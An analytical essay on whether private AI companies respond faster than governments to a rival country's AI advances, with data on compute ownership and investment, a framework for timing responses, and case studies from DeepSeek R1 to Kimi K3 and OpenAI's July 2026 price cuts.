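# Private AI companies as first responders to a rival country's advance

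## Why a rival's AI advance reaches companies first

Companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States the leading builders are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI; in China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. When developers in one country match or surpass the other country's best systems, the people who could build a competing system mostly work for companies. Those companies may respond with a new model, lower prices or more spending on data centres, possibly before any government has decided what to do. The releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 made how companies respond a practical question.

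International relations scholars have long called a state's effort to offset a rival's growing power "balancing". Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), divided it into internal balancing, where a state builds up its own strength, and external balancing, where it looks for allies. Internal balancing depends on mobilisation, which means turning a country's wealth, skills and industry into strength it can use. A country with plenty of money and good engineers may still take years to produce a weapon or a satellite.

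Much of the delay in a government's response to a rival's advance can come after everyone has noticed it. Officials have to agree that the advance matters, choose a response, find the money, hire people and sign contracts. Everyone in Washington knew when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. Congress still took until July 1958 to pass the law that created NASA, and the agency opened almost exactly a year after the launch. The first American satellite went up sooner, in January 1958, because an Army missile team already had a rocket that could lift it. The case for companies as first responders is that in AI, a handful of firms now have the working equipment and trained staff that the Army had then.

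That case rests on five premises, and it is quite possible to accept some and reject others:

1. Frontier capability sits in companies.
2. Companies react to a rival's advance sooner than governments do.
3. What companies do in reaction strengthens their country.
4. Company incentives fit national goals well enough.
5. Where the fit fails, governments can steer the companies.

A company could respond very quickly to a rival country's advance and still do little for its own country. If an American firm cuts its prices in response to a Chinese competitor's price cut, for example, that doesn't necessarily make the United States stronger. But the rest of the argument depends on companies having the capability in the first place.

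### Who builds the models and owns the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities made five together, other bodies made two, and academia alone made one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the list is incomplete, and its totals vary between versions. The report's PDF gives the United States 50 models and China 30, while the web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. The list would also miss any model that a government had built in secret. Even so, the omissions would have to be very unusual to overturn the companies' lead of 87 models to academia's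 one.

Private companies own most of the hardware, which makes a large secret programme less likely. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (It converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and its data do not capture every owner.) *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that 74.4% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Almost 94% of that is in private hands, and the remaining 6% or so is shared by everybody else in the country, including the federal government and universities.

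The firms that own the chips are often different from the firms that make the best-known models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning some in future. Epoch AI also thinks that most of this computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. A developer that wants to answer a rival quickly can therefore rent more from a large private stock, if it has the money, whereas no government department has a comparable reserve. Epoch expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could expand their computing power only about as fast as the world makes chips.

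Like the hardware, knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in companies. Egan and colleagues describe technical expertise as confined to a few of them, with the government trying to catch up. Outsiders cannot easily acquire this expertise from published material. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are also the least transparent. Officials can test what a model does, but they largely depend on its developers to learn how they built it.

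### Company money and public money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, while federal contracts and grants for AI totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of spending, so their ratio is not very meaningful. Hyperscalers' spending on their own data centres and chips is separate and larger, though not all of it is for AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts it at $156.1 billion in the first three months of 2026 and projects $770 billion for the year.

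The best evidence against a purely private response is the Pentagon's request for $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 to build an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and supercomputers, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. That is more than all the federal AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counted over twelve years. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, argues for government-owned infrastructure on grounds of cost in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and calls the present patchwork of separately bought clusters "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". Congress had not yet approved the money in May 2026, and the hyperscalers spend as much as the full request in about seventeen days at their first-quarter pace. DefenseScoop also reports that the department is in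 a hurry to fit commercial models into its operations, so the government would own the machines but still get many of its models from companies.

AI funding in China is more of a mix of private and state money. Quartz's summary of the Stanford index reports $12.4 billion of private AI investment there in 2025. It also reports that government guidance funds, which are state-backed pools that invest in favoured industries, have channelled an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. That averages about $7 billion a year, though the yearly amounts may have varied. Stanford HAI also counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China, about twice the 41 it finds in North America. But the guidance funds invested in firms, and firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot released the models. The premise that private companies build and fund AI therefore holds in China for building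 but is much weaker for funding, and the state's money probably gives it influence that Washington lacks.

### The contrast with the bomb and the rocket

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, point out that two earlier strategic technologies, nuclear weapons and spaceflight, had no immediate commercial use, so only a government would pay for them. AI attracted paying customers early. Capital markets now fund projects on a scale that once would have required government money, and the work runs on cloud computing, which the private sector had already mastered. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis on defence procurement, starts from the same observation that commercial industry mostly pays for AI and develops it for civilian purposes,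 and the military has to buy from it as a customer.

Companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb too. As Buchanan and Collins note, the Manhattan Project needed DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler. But the government chose the goal and paid for the work, and the companies were its contractors. AI companies choose their own goals and find the money themselves, so they can start responding to a foreign competitor without asking anyone in Washington. Saying that capability "sits in" companies is therefore a claim about who makes these decisions as much as about who employs the engineers.

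Both writers worked on technology in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. These ties are relevant because in the essay they argue that the hands-off model is reaching its limits and ask the government for several things the companies badly want.

### What governments still hold

They list electricity first, citing Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A new American data centre can wait years for environmental assessments and a grid connection, which utilities, federal agencies and state governments control.

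Governments also decide who may enter the country and which chips companies may export. About 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, according to a Georgetown University study that Buchanan and Collins cite, and in September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for the visa skilled workers use most often. Washington moved in April 2025 to cut China off from newer chips and reversed itself in July after heavy lobbying by industry. The government held the power throughout, but companies influenced how it used that power.

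The state also has classified data, national laboratories, and cyber-defence skills that Buchanan and Collins think no business can match. In their account, it has so far used this knowledge mainly for testing, as when the Department of Energy worked with Anthropic to find out whether frontier models contain dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The more ambitious Genesis Mission, which a presidential order set up in November 2025, puts the same department in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI. Stanford HAI notes the comparison with the Manhattan Project. However, Scientific American reports that the federal government has pledged $5 billion for AI in science while its overall research funding is due to fall.

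These powers all affect what goes into a model. A permit can determine how large a company's data centre will be in 2028, and an export rule can delay a rival's next generation of systems, but neither gives a government its own model to release the month after a foreign one appears. The objection is right that companies depend on the state, increasingly so over the longer term, but companies still have the capability today.

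A historical version of the objection holds that the public made this industry. AI grew partly out of government-funded science, including the research behind personal computing and the internet, and it still draws on such research. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that private capital cannot replace public spending on basic science, and criticises the White House for proposing sharp cuts to it in the 2027 budget. If that is right, the companies rely partly on past public research that is not being replenished. That would make their lead less durable without making it public property.

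Purchases are a stronger point, since a large customer can influence what a supplier makes. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the Department of Defense accounted for $90.7 billion of potential value in this year's federal AI contracts, or 98.9% of the total and about seventeen times the 2024 level. Potential value is what the contracts could come to, and actual spending may be far smaller. Even so, growth like that gives the Pentagon some influence over its suppliers, though that is different from having the capability itself.

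### An older idea about states and firms

If companies control the AI models while governments control permits, visas and export rules, neither can do much for long without the other. John Stopford, a business scholar, and Susan Strange, a political economist, described this kind of dependence in *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991). They argued that diplomacy had become triangular. Governments still negotiated with each other, but they now also had to negotiate with companies, and companies negotiated among themselves. States were competing for the means to create wealth, and firms controlled much of the technology and capital that states wanted.

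Their cases were Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, developing countries dealing with multinationals, many of them foreign, that could build their factories elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because an American AI company dealing with Washington is in its home country. But it could also build elsewhere. Buchanan and Collins warn that a shortage of electricity will push American firms to build strategically critical facilities abroad, probably in the Gulf, where a host government could switch them off.

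In "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space and are actors in world politics in their own right. As one example, he noted that social media companies suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol without any government telling them to.

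Stopford and Strange seem closer than Bremmer to being right about frontier AI. A social network can set rules for its users without asking anyone for land or a power line. A company that trains frontier models needs enormous amounts of land and power, as well as imported chips and often foreign staff, so it needs the government's cooperation every time it wants to grow. Bremmer's view does fit the short run. A president who wants an American model to set against a Chinese one has to get it from a company, which may have already released one for its own reasons.

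## What counts as a response, and how to time it

A company's new model may appear a few weeks after a foreign competitor's because the company hurried, or because the launch had been in its calendar since the previous year. From outside, the two look the same. People who argue over whether companies or governments "moved first" also tend to compare unlike things, such as a firm's price cut and a minister's speech. It helps to split a response into four stages:

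1. A statement is only words, such as a speech or a chief executive's post.
2. A commitment binds whoever makes it. Signing a contract, passing a law and promising customers a launch date are all commitments.
3. Delivery comes when the thing exists or applies, so that customers can use the model or officials can enforce the rule.
4. Effect comes when the gap with the rival changes.

The effect stage is the hardest to assign a date to, because somebody has to measure the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, borrows a method from school exams, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty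 solves it half the time. In an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. It also expressed the gap as time, finding that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

Both countries' models keep improving, so the gap can stay at eight months while companies on both sides work hard. A response's effect is therefore the difference between the actual gap and what it would otherwise have been. Which gap is measured also matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. This estimate is of the gap between open and closed models, which overlaps with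 the gap between China and the United States but is not the same.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer in one country releases a strong new model on day 0. In a second country, a minister promises a national response on day 2. That country's leading AI company cuts its prices on day 5, and on day 10 it tells customers that its next model, due on day 40, will come three weeks early. The model comes out on day 19 and is better than the foreign one. On day 60 the company orders a data centre. Parliament passes a law on day 240 to speed up grid connections, and the law takes effect on day 420. The data centre opens on day 620. Without the law, it would have waited until day 800 for power.

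Two other dates matter for timing. Share prices fall on day 7, when investors notice the foreign model, and a government laboratory publishes its tests of the model on day 45.

| Step | Who | Stage | Days after release | Days after market fall | Days after official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's speech | State | Statement | 2 | −5 | −43 |
| Price cut, effective at once | Company | Statement, commitment, delivery | 5 | −2 | −40 |
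| Earlier launch date promised | Company | Commitment | 10 | 3 | −35 |
| Model launched | Company | Delivery, effect | 19 | 12 | −26 |
| Data-centre order signed | Company | Commitment | 60 | 53 | 15 |
| Law passed | State | Commitment | 240 | 233 | 195 |
| Law takes effect | State | Delivery | 420 | 413 | 375 |
| Data centre opens | Both | Delivery, effect | 620 | 613 | 575 |

The state speaks three days before the company, but the company commits 235 days before the state and delivers 415 days before it. The company is also the first to affect the capability gap, 19 days after the release, while the state first affects it on day 620. If the company's new model had been no better than its old one, nothing would have changed the gap before day 620. The company and the state would then share the first effect, because the company paid for the data centre and the law brought the centre's opening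 forward by 180 days.

### When the clock starts

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Studies handle this delay differently. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network with a general audience, starts from 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists the release and its "market recognition" as separate events. The delay is hardly an issue for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, because markets reacted almost immediately.

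The day markets notice an advance is a poor guide to what the rival achieved, though its visibility makes it a tempting date from which to time responses. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites commentary that attributes part of the January fall to DeepSeek's claims of unusually cheap training, which worried investors about future demand for chips. Deutsche Bank also pointed to nervousness about the big technology companies' earnings, due the same week.

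Official confirmation can take much longer. The US government's evaluation of R1, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025, 253 days after the model's release. It compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with American models that had all come out after R1, so it did not settle how good R1 had been in January. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared much faster, seven days after K3's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights, but it covered only hacking skills.

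Waiting for confirmation helps because early claims can be wrong. K3 had been available for only hours when Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 put it level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI's tests put the lag at eight months. The testers also have a stake in the results. The R1 evaluation came with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", though CAISI chose its V4 benchmarks before it saw the results.

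In the invented case, the starting date changes how much faster the company looks than the state, although nobody has acted differently. When the clock starts at the release, the company looks 48 times as fast. If it starts when markets fall, the minister's speech and the price cut come before the event they were answering. Excluding them makes the promise of an earlier launch the company's first commitment, at 3 days against the state's 233, and the company looks 78 times as fast. Counting from the official test leaves only the data-centre order, at 15 days against 195, and the company looks 13 times as fast. The law comes 235 days after the price cut whichever date one picks, so differences in days are safer to quote than ratios.

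The release date is the best common starting point, mostly because it is public and neither side of the comparison chose it. A government could reasonably object that timing should start only once it has confirmed the advance, since it shouldn't spend public money based on a foreign company's press release. But the time it takes to confirm is part of the delay. In the example, the state takes 45 days to confirm the advance and another 195 to legislate, and reporting both figures is fairer than dropping the first.

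Even counting from a model's release can miss early responses. Albergotti (2025), in *The real DeepSeek revelation*, reported that OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, called DeepSeek's success the industry's "Sputnik moment" more than two weeks before the market fall. That was about a week or more before R1 came out, so he was presumably thinking of DeepSeek's earlier models. Companies in other industries also act early. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry*, found that established American airlines cut their fares substantially when the low-cost carrier Southwest threatened a route, before it had flown there. If an AI company expects a strong Chinese model in July and cuts its prices in June, a study that counts responses from July will miss the price cut.

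### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the counterfactual test, a step by a company or government counts as a response only if it would not have happened at that time without the rival's advance. Often the step would have come anyway, but later, and then only the difference in time counts. In the invented case, the company would have launched on day 40 but launched on day 19, so its response gave it 21 extra days of having the better model. From day 40 onwards, the company has what it would have had regardless, apart from any customers it won in the meantime. A launch on day 40 would not have been a response, however the company described it.

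The data-centre order would fail the test completely if board minutes later showed that the company had approved it a month before the foreign release. The order would still be useful to the country, and the law would still speed it up, but the company would have signed it on day 60 even without the foreign release.

Launch plans are rarely public, so the test is hard to apply. A recent example involves two American companies. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", delaying other projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the following month. Fortune (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct response. She said that the company had been building the model "for many months" and that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it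 is coming out this week". VentureBeat reported that the head of OpenAI's post-training team also said the release was long planned.

This could well be true, since nobody builds a frontier model in a month, but OpenAI also had a reason to say it, because customers don't like to buy from a company that seems panicked. A company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has the opposite incentive, and will probably describe the same launch as the nation's answer to China. Dates a company announced before the rival's release are much better evidence of whether a launch was a response than explanations it gives afterwards.

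The GPT-5.2 episode also shows why the test should remove only the foreign advance. An American company may be hurrying because of another American company. If it would have launched on the same day had there been no Chinese model, the launch was a response to a domestic competitor, even if it helped the country.

The timing of spending announcements can mislead because listed companies usually disclose their capital expenditure, the money they spend on data centres and chips, in quarterly results. A company that raises its budget just after one report may not disclose the change for about 90 days. Another may settle its budget long before a rival's release and publish it two days after. The R1 market fall came in an earnings week, so some large spending figures were almost certain to follow within days.

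Many apparent replies could be coincidence. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses 29 release dates from five leading developers in data from January 2024 to April 2026, or about one a month. If launches fell at random at that rate, there would be nearly an even chance of at least one in any 19-day stretch. Launches don't fall at random, because developers watch each other, but a short interval is still weak evidence by itself. Researchers can do better when they have many cases. *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses*, a study of American airlines, related the features of competitive moves to how many replies they drew and how long those replies took. Moves that threatened more competitors, or more important markets, drew more replies. There have been too few big international shocks in AI so far for that kind of analysis.

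### Price cuts and threats

A price cut passes through three of the stages in one day but may never reach the fourth. On day 5 the company's customers pay less for the same model, but its engineers know no more than they did on day 4. The cut does nothing to close a gap in capability, though it could increase the share of the world's developers who build on the country's models. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the agency's evaluation that autumn. Anyone who claims that a price cut counted as a response has to name the gap first, because otherwise it is too easy to choose whichever measure happened to move.

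A threat, by contrast, can have an effect without any commitment or delivery. Suppose that on day 2 the minister also threatens sanctions against cloud companies that host the foreign model, and that by day 12 they have all dropped it. The government has not signed or enforced anything, yet its threat has changed how many people use the rival's product. A timeline of only laws and orders would show no state action until day 240. It would be fair to date the effect to day 12 and credit it to the state if there is some evidence that the cloud companies dropped the model because of the threat, and not because it was unprofitable. The airlines that cut fares before Southwest arrived were also reacting to something that had not happened yet.

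### Not responding can be a choice

Waltz's theory suggests that states will balance against a dangerous rival. In *Unanswered Threats*, the political scientist Randall Schweller (2004) studies the many that did not, and calls this "underbalancing". The term includes states that fail to recognise a threat, choose not to react, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". In terms of the four stages, a government that misses the threat makes no statement, one that chooses not to react may talk without committing to anything, and one that responds feebly delivers something that has no effect. A timeline would show a blank or a long delay in all three cases, though the reasons differ.

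Schweller looks for those reasons in domestic politics. Herrington (2012), in *Review – Unanswered Threats*, lists his four factors: whether leaders agree about the threat and what to do, whether the elite is split into factions, whether society is divided, and whether the government is stable enough to ask its people for sacrifices. British leaders in the 1930s eventually agreed that Germany was dangerous, but they split over whether to appease it or to ally with France and the Soviet Union. They strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences but held back on wider rearmament, partly because voters wanted money for social programmes after the Depression. Schweller regards this as a half measure, though those air defences mattered a great deal in 1940. France changed prime minister thirty-five times under the Third Republic, and its leaders fell into three camps over Hitler, so it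 is hard to say that anyone there was in a position to choose.

Companies also choose not to respond. Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, examined whether a firm's reply depends on how much it relies on the market under attack and on how hard it would be for the attacker to retreat. An AI company that sells mostly to large businesses might reasonably ignore a cheap foreign chatbot. To distinguish a choice from slowness, one needs evidence that somebody considered a response and turned it down, such as a rejected budget or a vetoed bill. The date of that rejection is the date of the decision, which may be earlier than any other actor's decision.

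Schweller's definition of underbalancing is also stricter than the word suggests. In the book version, which Herrington quotes, a state underbalances only if the aggressor is dangerous and cannot be appeased, and if the state's own efforts are "essential to deter or defeat it". Officials who see an eight-month American lead in CAISI's evaluation might conclude that there is no danger yet, or that their own efforts aren't essential because the companies will respond anyway. Schweller calls leaving the work to others buck-passing, which normally means leaving it to another state. Leaving it to companies is sensible if their response narrows the gap or keeps it from widening. If they only cut prices or bring forward launches that were coming anyway, the government has underbalanced without realizing it.

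## Model releases and price cuts as the quick replies

A company that sells access to AI models loses customers if it ignores a better or cheaper competitor, and with them the money that would have paid for its next model. This gives it a reason to respond whichever country the competitor comes from. How hard it responds depends partly on how close the competitor is, a relationship economists have modeled.

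Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, model an industry of two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms compete on price, so their profits are thin and each has a lot to gain from pulling ahead. A firm that is behind earns nothing, and if price competition is fierce, it would earn little even after catching up. More competition therefore makes level firms try harder to innovate and laggards try less. They call the first the escape-competition effect and name the second after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who argued that firms innovate for the monopoly profits that follow.

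In the model, a firm chooses a rate *n* at which it moves up a step, and pays *n*²/2 for it. The leader earns a profit π. The intensity of competition, Δ, runs from 0.5, where level firms collude and split the leader's profit, to 1, where they undercut each other until they earn nothing. A laggard also catches up for free, by copying, at a rate *h*. If firms count future profits at full value, they choose these rates:

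- a level firm: *n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*
- a laggard: *n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2π) − *h* − *n*₀

Setting π = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3 gives these results:

| Competition between level firms | Profit of each when level | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a laggard | Share of time level | Innovations per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Δ = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| Medium (Δ = 0.725) | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
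| Price war (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, forming an "inverted U". It falls because intense competition makes tied firms break away quickly and laggards catch up slowly, so the industry spends most of its time with one firm behind and discouraged. That firm still tries a little in a price war, because it has to draw level before it can get ahead. The inverted U is shallow with these numbers and disappears with others.

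The evidence covers 311 London-listed companies from 1973 to 1994. Aghion and colleagues counted the companies' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition by profit margins. Patenting peaked where margins averaged about 5% of sales. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they checked the result using outside shocks such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and the curve relating patenting to competition kept its shape. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close.

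The model fits AI only in part. In the model the leader never invests, which is plainly untrue of OpenAI, and the gap never exceeds one step. Discouragement probably grows with the gap, because a company two generations behind has to succeed twice before it earns anything, but the 2005 paper doesn't show this. The prediction that companies respond hardest to their closest competitor does seem to apply to AI. Chinese developers are close to American ones in cheap models and further behind in the most advanced ones, where an American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. Open weights and distillation also make copying easier, which raises *h* and keeps firms level more of the time.

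### How a reply can come within days

The main training run of a frontier model takes months, after which the developer trains it further to make it useful, tests its safety, and prepares enough servers. A large developer therefore often has a model that is finished, or nearly so, but not yet public. GPT-5.6 was in this position in the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting OpenAI's announcement on his blog, writes that the company began with a limited preview for trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. The price was already published, but most customers couldn't buy the model until its public release about two weeks later.

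A company with an unreleased model can answer a rival by releasing it. If the model is not quite finished, the company can bring the launch forward by moving staff and computing power onto it, or by testing less. It can also let more people use an existing model, for example by adding it to the free version of a product. Publishing a model's weights takes little more than choosing a licence and uploading the files, though the company can't take the files back once others have copied them.

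These quick replies all depend on work the company did earlier. In the first two weeks, a company can change release dates, prices and terms of access, but it can hardly change its best model's capabilities.

### Replies to four advances

The dates below run from the release of the model that a company was supposedly answering.

| Advance | Reply | Date of reply | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Baidu announces its chatbot, Ernie Bot | 7 February 2023 | 69 |
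| | Baidu presents Ernie Bot, for invited users | 16 March 2023 | 106 |
| | Alibaba presents Tongyi Qianwen | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| | Ernie Bot opens to the public | 31 August 2023 | 274 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Press reports Meta's "war rooms" | 26 January 2025 | 6 |
| | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max | 29 January 2025 | 9 |
| | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's "code red" | 1 December 2025 | 13 |
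| | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | by 30 July 2026 | 14 or fewer |
| | Meta releases Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 25 |

The Chinese replies to ChatGPT are the slowest and the easiest to credit to a foreign advance. Baidu had been building language models called Ernie since 2019, so it would have had some model in 2023 anyway. But it had no public chatbot like ChatGPT, and it announced one only after ChatGPT had become famous. Because it had no finished product ready, it needed more than three months, and even then it showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu was not losing Chinese customers to it directly. The greater danger was that Alibaba or another Chinese company would launch a rival chatbot first. Baidu then waited until August for the government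 approval that Chinese rules required before a public launch.

Under the counterfactual test, OpenAI's launch of o3-mini on 31 January 2025 was not a response to R1. Sam Altman had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1's release, he wrote that it was finished and a couple of weeks away. The launch looks at first like the clearest case of a company answering a foreign rival within days because, four days before it, Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would move up some planned releases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman, Nvidia and Trump weigh in on Deepseek's market impact* (2025).

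Some smaller steps around the launch of o3-mini probably were replies to R1. On 23 January Altman announced that free users would get o3-mini, their first OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). In February OpenAI began to show users more of the model's reasoning, and Altman credited R1, which already displayed its own in full, for the change. A chief executive has little reason to credit a competitor falsely, so this is better evidence than any launch date. He also conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. On 5 August 2025, 197 days after R1, the company released gpt-oss, its first language model with published weights since GPT-2 in 2019. It's hard to say what OpenAI would have done without DeepSeek, but of all its steps that year, this one looks most like a policy change caused by a Chinese model.

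Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, relays a report that Meta had set up four teams of engineers to study DeepSeek. Two were reportedly to work out how DeepSeek had made training and running its models so cheap, a third was to find out which data it had used, and the fourth was to consider how Meta might restructure its Llama models along similar lines. A Meta director had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might beat the next Llama. The company said that it regularly evaluates all competing models. Both accounts can be true, since a company that does this routinely may also assign more engineers to it when a competitor's model causes concern.

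Meta had planned to release Llama 4 in "early 2025" before anyone there had seen R1, and it came out on 5 April. It was the first Llama built as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text and that DeepSeek had used before. Meta probably had to choose this design before R1 came out in January, perhaps with DeepSeek's 2024 models in mind. A war room set up in January could have improved Llama 4 only a little, though it could do much more for the next model.

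Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most Chinese businesses are closed, so it was evidently in a hurry. It compared the model with several others and claimed to beat DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek is also Chinese, so Alibaba would have had reason to hurry even without any foreign advance.

The same goes for GPT-5.2, since Google and OpenAI are both American. OpenAI launched it only ten days after the code red, while press reports had expected it later in December. If those reports were right, OpenAI moved the launch up by at most twenty days.

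The releases around Kimi K3 were a similar mixture. 凤凰网's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), a Chinese report relaying CNBC, lists Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among them. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as about equal to Fable 5, its expensive June model, on coding and office work, at half the price. Google claimed that a task on Gemini 3.6 Flash costs less than on K3. A marketing team can add a comparison with K3 in an afternoon, but neither company had time to train its model after K3 came out. K3 may have affected the release dates or prices, but neither company had announced anything in advance that would let us check, as OpenAI had with o3-mini.

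Meta's Muse Glimmer may not be a response to K3, though both are open-weight models. Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models since 2023, so it didn't need a Chinese example to do it again. The launch would count as a response if Meta had planned to keep Glimmer closed, or to release it later, and changed its mind after July.

### What it costs to serve a model

Developers usually charge other businesses by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. They quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). A price of "$0.20/$1.20" for GPT-5.6 Luna means 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

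The cost of serving a customer is mostly time on expensive chips. If a server costs $30 an hour to own and run and produces 20 million tokens in that hour, each million tokens costs the company $1.50. If engineers get 25 million tokens an hour from the same server, the cost falls to $1.20. Such gains are often possible because chips sit idle part of the time. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, attributes this to needless movement of data in memory, parts of the system waiting for each other, and badly arranged data.

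Unlike the serving cost, the training cost has already been spent and doesn't grow with the number of customers. A company can therefore cut its price almost to the serving cost without losing money on any single request, though it won't earn much towards the next model.

### OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after K3 and about three weeks after GPT-5.6's public release, it cut the price of the smallest by 80% and the middle one by 20%.

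| Model | Before 30 July (input/output) | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, smallest | $1.00/$6.00 | $0.20/$1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, middle | $2.50/$15.00 | $2.00/$12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, largest | $5.00/$30.00 | unchanged |
| Kimi K3, for comparison | $3.00/$15.00 | unchanged |

Several news reports presented the cuts as an answer to China. AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) is a typical headline, and 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026) points out that Terra, which it considers the stronger model, now costs less than K3. But even before the cut, Terra's input price was lower than K3's and its output price was the same. Semafor quotes a China specialist who called K3 an attempt to shed the reputation of Chinese models as the cheap alternative. K3 was too expensive to force an 80% cut in Luna's price.

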